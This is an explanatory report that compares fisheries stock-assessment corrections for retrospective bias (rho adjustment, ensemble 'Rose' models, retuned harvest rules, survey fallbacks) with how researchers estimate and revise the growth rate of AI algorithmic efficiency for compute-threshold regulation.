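Analysts can often remove a retrospective pattern by raising the recorded catch, raising natural mortality (M) or altering the survey data, but they can rarely tell which change is right. Christopher Legault, who wrote the 2009 working group report, proposed making many such changes, each in a separate model, and basing catch advice on the whole set. This is called the Rose approach, after Juliet's line about a rose by any other name, because it doesn't require identifying the cause of the pattern.

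Andrushchenko, Legault and Barrett (2019), in *Alternative Methodologies for Providing Interim Catch Advice for Eastern Georges Bank Cod*, demonstrated the approach on witch flounder, a New England flatfish whose age-based assessment had failed peer review. They multiplied either the catch or M by up to five from a chosen year onward and refitted the model each time. Three versions raised the whole catch from 2000, 2005 or 2010, three raised M from the same years, one raised only the catch of young fish, and one raised only the catch of old fish. Some multiplier brought rho for spawning stock biomass (SSB) within 0.05 of zero in every version except the one that raised only the catch of young fish.

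Andrushchenko and colleagues then projected the stock forward at a standard fishing rate to see how much the fleet could catch. For the models with missing catch, they also had to subtract the unreported catch to get the official limit. If boats take three times what they report, and the stock can support a catch of 900 tonnes according to the model, the official limit has to be 300 tonnes, because the fleet will take another 600 without reporting it.

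The resulting advice for 2016 ranged from 222 to 572 tonnes, with a mean of 363. The unadjusted original model gave 708 tonnes. Every explanation led to a lower limit, but the highest of these was 2.6 times the lowest. Andrushchenko and colleagues meant the eight versions only as an illustration. A full application would also include gradual changes and more starting years, and analysts would drop models that fit the data badly.

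*Rose vs. Rho* compares the catch advice and stock status from the two approaches in four examples whose retrospective patterns differ in strength and direction. The results differed enough that Legault advises managers who use the rho adjustment to consider a more suitable control rule or risk buffer. He prefers the Rose approach when scientists have plenty of time and expertise, and the rho adjustment otherwise.

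The results can differ partly because a Rose model includes the suspected cause in the forecast, whereas a rho-adjusted projection starts with fewer fish but keeps the old assumptions.

The average also depends on which models the analysts include. Huynh and colleagues built three models of Gulf of Maine cod, and the mean of their maximum sustainable yields is about 3,760 tonnes a year. That is nearly six times what the stock could yield if higher natural mortality were the whole explanation. Adding a second model with missing catch would probably raise the mean further, without any new evidence about the stock.

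Averaging did poorly for cod in the simulations by Huynh and colleagues, but they averaged two models that still had retrospective patterns, so the result is not direct evidence against the Rose approach. In January 2024 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission noted that nobody had yet tested the Rose approach by simulation. Such a test takes a lot of work because every simulated assessment requires a set of models. Brooks and Brodziak (2024) addressed part of the problem in *Simulation Testing Performance of Ensemble Models When Catch Data Are Underreported*. They observed that analysts lacked guidance on how to build such sets and evidence on whether they outperform single models.

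### Tuning the rule to a biased estimate

Managers can also accept that the estimate will be too high and choose a rule that works anyway. Goto and colleagues tested this for North Sea saithe, a relative of cod. Its harvest control rule has two settings, a target fishing mortality (F) and a trigger biomass:

F = target F × min(1, estimated SSB / trigger biomass)

The fleet fishes at the target F when estimated SSB is above the trigger, and F falls in proportion to estimated SSB below it. The existing settings were a target of 0.35 and a trigger of 250,000 tonnes, so an estimate of 200,000 tonnes would give an F of 0.28.

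The team ran a closed-loop simulation from 2018 to 2038, with a new assessment every year and 1,000 runs for each scenario. After each assessment, they raised the estimated number of fish at every age in the terminal year by 10 to 50 percent, depending on the scenario, and lowered the estimate of F by the same percentage. The forecast and the catch rule then used the altered figures. One scenario left the estimates unaltered for comparison. The risk of depletion was the highest probability in any single year of a period that SSB would be below 107,297 tonnes, the lowest level on record. A long-term risk of up to 5 percent counted as acceptable.

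Under the existing rule, the bias at first benefited the fleet, raising the median catch by 15 to 44 percent from 2019 to 2023. Over the same years, SSB fell by as much as 30 percent, and the risk of depletion rose as much as 17-fold, from 2 percent to about one in three. From 2029 to 2038, the median catch was about the same with or without bias, but the stock was up to 35 percent smaller, and catch limits varied up to 72 percent more from year to year. The risk of depletion was 2 to 13 times the baseline of 1.5 percent. The existing rule kept that risk at or below 5 percent only when the bias was about 16 percent or less.

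An overestimate delays the rule's response. If the estimate is 50 percent too high, it does not fall below the 250,000-tonne trigger until the stock itself is below about 167,000 tonnes.

Goto and colleagues then tried 192 combinations of target and trigger for each level of bias. They chose the combination that gave the highest median catch while keeping the long-term risk at or below 5 percent.

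| Bias | Target F | Trigger (tonnes) | Median catch, 2019–2023 (tonnes) | Median catch, 2029–2038 (tonnes) | Depletion risk, 2019–2023 | Depletion risk, 2029–2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (existing rule) | 0.35 | 250,000 | 92,464 | 116,700 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.33 | 250,000 | 101,786 | 116,288 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.31 | 270,000 | 103,545 | 116,154 | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 0.27 | 310,000 | 93,047 | 115,984 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
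| 40% | 0.26 | 310,000 | 101,131 | 115,863 | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 310,000 | 104,943 | 115,730 | 3.3% | 2.8% |

The retuned rules kept the risk below 3.5 percent at every level of bias. They reduced the long-term catch by less than 1 percent compared with the existing rule under an unbiased assessment. The fleet would notice a larger loss, because it would compare its catch with what the existing rule allowed under the biased assessment. With a bias of 50 percent, the existing rule would have given a median catch of about 133,000 tonnes in the first five years, and retuning reduces that by about a fifth.

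Retuning the target has much the same effect as dividing the estimate by one plus rho, since multiplying each new target by one plus the bias gives between 0.35 and 0.38, near the original target. Managers still need to know roughly how large the bias is. If they tuned the rule for a 50 percent bias and there was none, a stock estimated at 250,000 tonnes would be fished at an F of 0.20 instead of 0.35, and the catch would be more than a third lower in the first year.

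As the bias grew from 10 to 50 percent, the share of combinations that met the risk limit also fell, from 84 to 29 percent. A cap on yearly changes to the catch limit, which fishing communities often favor, would probably not make up for a badly chosen rule. Goto and colleagues warn that a cap can prevent managers from cutting catches fast enough when the stock declines.

The study covers one stock that was in good condition at the start, and it imposes the bias directly instead of simulating a cause. A real retrospective pattern can grow, shrink or change direction, as the one for Atlantic striped bass did. A rule tuned to the old bias would then have the wrong settings.

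### A standing margin below the limit

US fisheries rules include a margin for scientific uncertainty whether or not an assessment has a retrospective pattern. Scientists first calculate the overfishing limit, the catch that would result from fishing at the rate for maximum sustainable yield. They then set a lower figure, the acceptable biological catch. New England usually sets its margin by targeting 75 percent of the limiting fishing rate.

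For Cape Cod and Gulf of Maine yellowtail flounder, the SSC, a scientific committee that advises the region's managers, recommended an overfishing limit of 1,136 tonnes for 2020 and an acceptable catch 28 percent lower, at 823 tonnes. This margin was in addition to the assessment's own correction for its retrospective pattern. The committee also kept the acceptable catch at 823 tonnes, the lowest figure in the three-year projection, for 2021 and 2022.

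This kind of margin works best against random errors, which make the estimate too high in some years and too low in others. Suppose the estimate is typically off by about 30 percent (a standard deviation of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale) and errors are independent from year to year. With a target of 75 percent, the fleet overfishes only if the estimate is more than a third too high. The table shows the effect of adding a systematic overestimate to the random error.

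| Systematic overestimate | Chance of overfishing in a given year | Chance of overfishing five years in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | About 0.01% |
| 25% | 41% | 1% |
| 64% | 75% | 25% |

Without a systematic error, a year of overfishing is usually followed by years in which the fleet takes less than it could, and the stock can recover. With an overestimate of 64 percent, the average Wiedenmann and Jensen found in New England, overfishing becomes normal. To bring the yearly chance of overfishing back to 17 percent, managers would have to aim for about 46 percent of the limiting rate instead of 75 percent.

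A margin based on the assessment's confidence interval has the same weakness. An assessment can be precise and still far too high, and its narrow interval would then produce a small margin.

Wiedenmann and Jensen also tested ways to lower New England's catch targets further. Dropping the projections and keeping the catch fixed between assessments lowered the targets most, probably because a projection that starts with too many fish also forecasts growth from fish that do not exist. Adjusting the starting numbers for the retrospective pattern also lowered them considerably. Neither step alone prevented overfishing for most stocks, but combinations did better.

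### Falling back on the survey

If the pattern is bad enough, reviewers may reject the assessment altogether, and managers then need another way to set the catch limit. In the northeastern United States, scientists must name in advance a backup method for every age-based assessment. The backup has to be simple enough to need only a minor review.

ICES prepared a similar fallback for Faroese cod, haddock and saithe in 2022. Its reviewers first tried to repair the full assessments by adding data on the ages of fish caught in the current year. This reduced the retrospective patterns but did not remove them, and fixing other problems reduced them further. The reviewers recommended keeping the repaired assessments but also built a simpler Category 3 assessment for each stock in case the next year's data brought the patterns back. They set the conditions for switching beforehand, which makes it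 harder for anyone to choose a method because they like the catch limit it gives.

Eastern Georges Bank cod, which Canada and the United States manage jointly, had no such fallback ready. Its two assessment models fitted the surveys poorly and had strong, worsening retrospective patterns. Scientists gave no catch advice for the 2020 fishing year while they looked for alternatives.

Managers have used a version of a survey-based method for witch flounder. Analysts estimate the biomass by dividing the survey catch by the share of fish the trawl is thought to catch. The fleet may then take the same fraction of that biomass as it has taken on average in recent years. This catch advice does not depend on a model that must reconcile old catches with new surveys, so conflict between them cannot produce a retrospective pattern. In the simulations by Legault and colleagues, the method did well in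 most scenarios, limiting overfishing and keeping SSB above its target on average.

Most survey-based methods provide no reliable biomass target, so managers cannot judge how healthy the stock is or use a rule like the one for saithe, which lowers F as the stock falls below a trigger. The recent harvest rate may also have been too high. If the survey indicates 10,000 tonnes of fish, and boats have reported 1,000 tonnes but taken 2,500, the recorded harvest rate is 10 percent. The rule then allows another 1,000 tonnes, and the fleet again takes a quarter of the stock. Legault and colleagues found that this method allowed little recovery when the stock was already depleted and boats underreported their catch.

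When catch was missing, several other survey-based methods led to overfishing in nearly every year, as did an ensemble that used the median advice from eight methods. Cutting the advice by 25 percent reduced F considerably for the worst methods, but not below the level for maximum sustainable yield. Three other methods prevented most overfishing but left SSB more than 50 percent above its target on average, so the fleet gave up catch that the stock could have supported.

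The simulations covered only one type of groundfish and retrospective patterns with a rho of about 0.5, so they do not settle which method is best for a particular stock. The method New England uses for skates performed poorly in the simulations, but six of the seven skate species there are in good condition.

### Who pays if the response is wrong

None of these responses requires scientists to identify the cause, but each depends on an assumption about the error.

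| Response | What has to be true | Main danger if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Rho adjustment | The next revision will resemble past ones | The correction is too small, too large or in the wrong direction |
| Rose approach | The set includes models close to the truth | The average reflects the choice of models |
| Retuned rule | The bias is about as large as managers assumed | The target is too high, or the fleet gives up catch for nothing |
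| Fixed margin | Any overestimate is smaller than the margin | Overfishing continues year after year |
| Survey-based rule | The survey tracks the stock and boats report their catch | The rule repeats a harvest rate that was already too high |

Too large a correction reduces today's fleet's catches more than necessary, while too small a correction leaves fewer fish for whoever fishes the stock later. The two groups may be different people, since a crew that goes out of business while catches are small will not benefit from the recovery.

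A fixed margin also reduces catch in fisheries that did not need one. For example, assessments had already underestimated pollock and Gulf of Maine haddock, and the margin reduced those fleets' catch further. A correction specific to each stock avoids this, but only if scientists can tell which assessments are too high.

How well a response works still depends on the cause of the retrospective pattern. When Legault and colleagues simulated higher natural mortality, the rho-adjusted assessment usually led to light fishing. When they simulated missing catch, it led to heavy overfishing if the stock started out in fairly good condition, but worked well if the stock was depleted. They recommend developing harvest control rules specifically for assessments with retrospective patterns.

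## How algorithmic efficiency is estimated and why the estimates lag

A regulator can correct a compute threshold for rising efficiency only with an estimate of how fast efficiency is rising. Researchers infer that rate from how much compute developers used, how capable the resulting models were and when they came out. They track which model used the least compute to reach a given level of capability, fit a statistical model to many AI models at once, or train old and new designs side by side. Their central estimates range from less than 2× to about 60× a year.

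### The cheapest model at a given capability

The Chinese company Alibaba released two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the newer one, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. A tenfold fall in training compute over that period is equivalent to about 40× a year.

Aaron Scher made this kind of comparison systematically in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. The method has three steps:

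1. Choose a level of capability, such as a score of 30 on the index.
2. List the models that reached it in order of release, and keep only those that used less compute than every earlier one.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Its slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

Scher did this for levels five points apart, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell by 8.6× a year at a score of 20, by 17× at 30 and by about 30,000× at 45. The median across levels was 16×. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was 57×, hence the "60×" in the title.

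The result at 45 shows how the method can fail. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute, but AI training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Anson Ho describes a similar case in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI. About a month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 matched it with a fifth of the compute, a pace that would make efficiency grow more than 200 million-fold a year.

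One critic argued that a few inefficient models, mainly Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, drove the whole result. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim but still thought the drop in the average was significant, given how few models were removed. The median is the safer figure, but it could still be far off because the rates differ so much between neighboring levels.

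Several other problems can push this kind of estimate up. Developers may train newer models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Because the method picks out the lowest compute figures, a mistakenly low one can determine the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× because of two such mistakes. Some newer models also reach their scores by reasoning at length before they answer, which shifts computation from training to use and is why the newer Qwen model costs more to run than the older one.

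Newer models can also learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it learned from while using 3 percent of the compute, not counting the compute that went into the larger model. Scher counts distillation as progress because companies catch up this way. But distillation does not reduce the compute needed to reach a new level of capability for the first time.

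### Separating compute from efficiency with statistics

A statistical model can combine evidence from models of very different capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 AI models on a single capability scale, using their results on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

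where log is the natural logarithm, k describes how much capability rises with compute, and b describes the quality of the developer's methods and data.

Compute has grown as methods have improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that Meta trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Three Llama families, with four models each, gave an average k of 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to capability.

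For any other model, b is what remains after subtracting the contribution of compute. Among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant while b rises by that much, k × log(compute) has to fall by 0.297. The compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

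| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

(The published figures are rounded, so the last column does not follow exactly from the others.)

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute does less for capability, better methods must account for more of the past improvement, so b rises faster. It also takes more compute to match each unit of b. With the rise in b held at 0.297, a k of 0.12 would give an estimate of about 12×, and the faster rise in b accounts for the rest of the increase. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

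The central estimate also rose from 6× to 9× when the team followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones. The equation assumes that k never changes, meaning that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. The team did not have enough data to test this assumption.

In a statistically simpler 2024 study, Ho and other researchers fitted one equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They treated efficiency as a function of the date alone and estimated that it grew about 3× a year. This assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that they do not, and that the differences can bias the estimate up or down. In Epoch AI's review, Ho accepts that growth could be up to nine times slower than the 2024 study found, and calls the criticism "potentially quite a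 devastating rebuttal".

An invented example shows how the bias arises. Suppose ten times the compute always adds 10 points of capability, and one company's methods are worth 5 points more than its rival's. If the company with better methods also uses ten times the compute, its model will be 15 points ahead. An analyst who assumes equal methods will credit all 15 points to the tenfold difference in compute. The next year, compute grows tenfold and capability rises by 20 points. The analyst credits 15 points to compute and 5 to efficiency, and concludes that efficiency grew 2.2× when it grew 10×.

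Suppose the company with worse methods had used ten times the compute instead. Its lead would have been only 5 points, so the analyst would credit compute with 5 of the next year's 20 points and attribute the remaining 15 to a 1,000× growth in efficiency.

Estimating k within a single family avoids this confusion, because its models share the same methods. But it relies on 12 models from one company to represent the whole industry.

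### Training old and new designs side by side

In an experiment, researchers can change the methods and hold everything else constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started with a small transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

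Most of the components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 1.44×, and a newer activation function (part of the calculation inside each layer) by 1.17×. Multiplying the individual gains also overstated the combined gain. The gains from four components tested one at a time multiplied to 3.43×, but when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, the difference was only 1.33×.

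They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. At small scale the transformer was about 8× as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, brought the total to 76×. The 2024 study by Ho and others had estimated a gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to transformers improved efficiency by 352×. The other scale-dependent improvement was Chinchilla, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data, which gave a 3.7× gain at that scale. The remaining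 improvements contributed another 2.6×.

Together these account for about 3,360× of the estimated 22,000×, according to the main text of the revised paper, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The paper's abstract and the abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference still give an earlier figure of 6,930×, which would leave a factor of 3.2.

Both totals are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used no more than about 10^18 FLOP. The final runs took three days on eight graphics processors. The transformer's error falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, and the extrapolation depends on the gap between the two rates. When Gundlach and colleagues made this gap 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

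If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured growth rate of efficiency also depends on which model researchers use for comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, describes a hypothetical in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM would keep growing, so efficiency would seem to improve every year without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case, in which the efficiency of one series of models grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

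### A best guess and a newer experiment

In a review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the later stage when developers turn a raw language model into an assistant or teach it to reason through problems. Ho stresses that the guess could easily change.

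Different methods all produced estimates of several times a year, which is one reason to believe that algorithmic efficiency grows fast. The earlier example of gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 also suggests growth of 2× to 5× a year. But GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and at 10× a year their efficiency would differ by a factor of about a million. Ho doubts that design changes alone could explain so large a difference, because the two models are not that different. Better training data probably explains a large part of it, and gains that grow with scale may explain more of it.

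In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the contribution of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency by 12× over the period and better recipes by 3.7×.

Using the newest recipe and the newest data together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, well short of the 44× from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han caution that their models were too small to show every improvement, and that they tested only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. They also left out data written by human experts or other AI models. Their result is therefore consistent with a much higher rate for the largest models, but researchers have reproduced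 little of that rate in experiments.

### Why gains become visible late

As in a stock assessment, the evidence is thinnest for the most recent period.

If a developer uses a more efficient method to build a more capable model, a comparison at fixed capability won't show the gain until somebody trains a model that matches an older one with less compute. In Scher's main analysis, capability levels 50, 55 and 60 each had only two record-setting models, all released in August or September 2025, and Scher gave these levels no weight. Level 65 had only one such model, which was too few to calculate a slope.

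This delay makes early estimates of efficiency too low. As researchers learn about more models that existed by a given date, the lowest known compute for a capability at that date can only fall, unless they find mistakes in the old figures. The estimated growth rate can rise or fall. Suppose the lowest known compute for some capability was 10^25 FLOP in January and 5 × 10^24 in December, a gain of 2×. If a company later reveals that it had a December model with the same capability that took 2 × 10^24, the gain rises to 5×. If it instead reveals a January model that took 6 × 10^24, the gain falls to 1.2×.

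Such gaps are common because many companies do not disclose their training compute. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, and may have used less compute, but Scher had no reliable figure for it. Including it could have lowered the growth rate at that level. Early models are missing too. GPT-4 was the first model in Scher's data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 on the index, although weaker models had probably passed some of those levels earlier. Missing compute figures therefore do not push the growth rate in any one direction unless they are concentrated among early models or among recent ones.

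Post-training can also make estimates too low or too high. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models had brought a gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. An estimate limited to pre-training is too low because it leaves out this gain. An estimate based on benchmark scores includes the gain, but it is too high if it omits the compute that developers spent on post-training.

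Unrecorded compute distorts the trend only if its share of the total changes over time, as with missing catch in a fishery. If the share rises from 5 percent to 50 percent in a year, that year's efficiency gain will look 1.9 times as large as it was. Scher thought the share was below 10 percent for most models in the data, but noted that Grok 4 had used a lot of post-training compute.

New kinds of training also take time to appear in the data. Ho and colleagues found that extrapolating the capability trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated how capable the following year's models were, probably because reasoning models spread quickly.

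Small experiments can miss improvements, such as the Chinchilla correction, that matter only at large scale. The table applies a formula from Gundlach and colleagues to training runs of different sizes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain from the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^21 | 1.8× |
| 10^23 | 7× |
| 10^25 | 46× |

A researcher working at 10^19 FLOP would have gained almost nothing by correcting the mistake. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly for this reason and partly because the large training runs needed to expose it were expensive. For improvements of this kind, early estimates from small experiments understate the gains for the large models that a compute threshold is meant to cover.

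Other improvements may shrink with scale, so small experiments may also overestimate gains. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. If so, the 12× gain they measured from data, which was the larger part of the total gain they found, is too high for the largest models.

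## Whether efficiency estimates drift in one direction

Efficiency estimates have a retrospective pattern only if researchers keep revising their figures for the same past years in the same direction. The best-known estimates have risen since 2020, but they cover different years and measure different things, so the rise may have other explanations.

### Estimates by date of publication

The early studies covered image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much training compute a network needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. Gundlach and colleagues recount that this requirement had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) put the rate at about 2.5× a year.

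Ho and others (2024) found that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months. Epoch AI gives a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval of 1.8× to 5.3×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also estimated 3×, and Epoch AI lists their interval as 2× to 40×.

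Two much lower figures followed in 2026. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes counts improvements to the core learning algorithm one at a time. Byrnes allows a factor of two or three for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and two for everything else. These multiply to somewhat less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes leaves out the switch to transformers, better data, post-training and techniques for handling long texts. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and asked readers for corrections.

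Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition. Since 2024, contestants have raced to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 until it predicts a fixed text collection to a set accuracy, using eight graphics processors. Nearly all the time they saved came from needing fewer operations, and the total gain was roughly 30×. The starting design dates from 2019, so Gundlach spreads the gain over seven years and gets 1.6× a year. Spreading it over the competition's two years would give more than 5× a year, but would credit contestants with inventing methods they may have taken from earlier research.

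| Published | Source | What it covers | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| 2022 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 2.5× |
| 2024 | Ho and others | Language models, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| 2025 | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language models, mostly pre-training | 3× |
| 2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | Gains traced to known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.2× |
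| 2025 | Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability, models up to 2025 | 6× |
| 2025 | Scher | Benchmark capability including distillation, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) |
| 2026 | Byrnes | Core algorithm beyond the transformer, since 2018 | 1.3× |
| 2026 | Gundlach | Small models with fixed data and size, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| 2026 | Patel and Han | Small models, recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× |

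Estimates for language models alone have spread in both directions, from 3× in 2024 to between 2.2× and 16× in 2025 and between 1.3× and 10× in 2026. The high estimates include gains from anything that raises benchmark scores, including better data and some post-training. The three lowest come from a count limited to the core algorithm and from two studies of small models. The most quoted figures, by contrast, rise from 1.7× to 3× and then to 6× or more.

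The estimates also depend more on the method than on the date. Ho and colleagues got 6× a year from their main approach, but Epoch AI notes that an ordinary regression in the same study gave 20× and direct comparisons between models gave about 10×. The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, whereas the central estimate less than doubled between 2020 and 2024.

Efficiency may also have started to grow faster. Ho and colleagues detected an acceleration in the capability of leading models in April 2024, when yearly growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units on their scale. This is weak evidence by itself, since their detector also found accelerations in 38 percent of simulated data sets that contained none. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the same method to a growing collection of benchmarks, also suggests an acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14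 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

More compute also raises capability, so neither result isolates efficiency. But Ho observes in a February 2026 review that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that efficiency gains sped up. In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, says the pace has probably increased a lot since, and guesses about 4× a year.

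If efficiency growth accelerated, later estimates would be higher even if the earlier ones were correct. Suppose efficiency grew 2.5× a year from 2012 to 2023 and 10× a year in the two years after that. A study of the first period would find 2.5×, a study of all 13 years would find 3.1×, and a study of the last two years would find 10×. Published in that order, the three correct results would look like a series of upward revisions. Similarly, if a fish stock grows between two assessments, a higher second estimate does not mean that the first was too low.

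### The same years estimated again

A stricter test is to compare two estimates for the same period or the same innovation. The table lists six such pairs.

| Quantity | Earlier figure | Later figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in language models, 2012–2023 | 22,000× in total | 6,930× accounted for | Down |
| Gains accounted for, 2012–2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× | Down |
| Yearly growth in the 2024 study by Ho and others, with updated data | 3× | 3× | None |
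| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | Almost 8× | 352× | Up |
| Gains in small models, 2019–2023 | 2.85× | 6.77× | Up |
| Core algorithm beyond the transformer, since 2018 | 3× to 5× | Almost 10× | Up |

In the first pair, the yearly rate falls from 2.5× to 2.2×, but the two figures do not estimate the same total. Ho and others fitted an equation to the whole field, whereas Gundlach and colleagues added up the innovations they could measure or find in the literature. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining factor of about three could come from data selection, better ways of splitting text into units, or many small innovations they did not examine. Their extrapolation is also too uncertain to contradict the older figure, since the range they later gave, 485× to 35,860×, corresponds to 1.8× to 2.6× a year.

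The two versions in the second pair have the same authors, period and purpose. The revised paper accounts for about half as much gain as the first version, which lowers the yearly rate from 2.2× to 2.1×. In fisheries terms, this is a comparison of published assessments rather than a peel.

The third pair is the only one in which researchers mainly added data to an existing method. According to Epoch AI, the central estimate stayed at 3×, but the 95 percent interval widened to between 1.5× and 64×. A critic had found a bug in the original code, but it made little difference to the numbers. Extra data usually narrows the uncertainty about old year classes in a fish stock, but here it widened the uncertainty about a period that had already ended.

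For transformers, the increase depends on the size of the training run. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the switch to transformers was equivalent to almost two years of progress, which is just under 8× if the compute needed halves every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues read the same study as implying about 60×. Their own figure of 352× applies to a large training run in 2023, and the gain was in single digits at the smallest scale they tested. The 2024 study estimated the Chinchilla correction at 8 to 16 months of progress, or 2× to 4× at the same halving rate, and the later figure of 3.7× is within that range.

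The fifth pair comes from the speedrun. Gundlach found that the earlier experiments implied a gain of 2.85× between 2019 and 2023, and the speedrun 6.77×. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only on small models or only in the competition, but Gundlach also thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations. The 6.77× figure is the seven-year average rate compounded over four years, so if progress was slower before 2023 than after, the true gain for those four years is lower.

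Byrnes raised the last estimate in February 2026 after commenters pointed out improvements that the first version had omitted. Adding up known innovations is prone to this kind of upward revision, because other people can supply innovations that the first person missed. But the count by Gundlach and colleagues fell when they revised it.

The six pairs therefore have no common direction, and they are too few and too different to average. They show no pattern like the one in fish stocks, where older estimates turned out too high for 152 of 229 stocks.

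### Forecasts that came out too low

Ho and colleagues' forecast from data up to September 2024 resembles a retrospective peel, and it came out slightly too low. They chose that cutoff because every model that advanced the frontier afterward was a reasoning model, which made it close to a worst case for the forecast. The result therefore doesn't show how large the error would be at an ordinary cutoff.

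A peel would compare two estimates of how capable models were in September 2024. This test instead extends the line by a year, so its result also depends on what happened afterward, including the arrival of reasoning models, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier scores. The fishery equivalent would be judging an assessment of this year's stock by how well it predicted next year's young fish.

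Other AI forecasts have erred in the same direction. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost all forecasters had underestimated progress. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

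These errors were in forecasts of how AI systems and companies would perform, and better efficiency is only one possible cause. Developers can also raise scores by using more compute, and revenue also depends on customers. A forecaster could know exactly how efficient today's methods are and still underestimate next year's models. Todd's results give reason to doubt cautious forecasts of capability, but they do not show that researchers underestimate past efficiency gains.

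### New scores for old models

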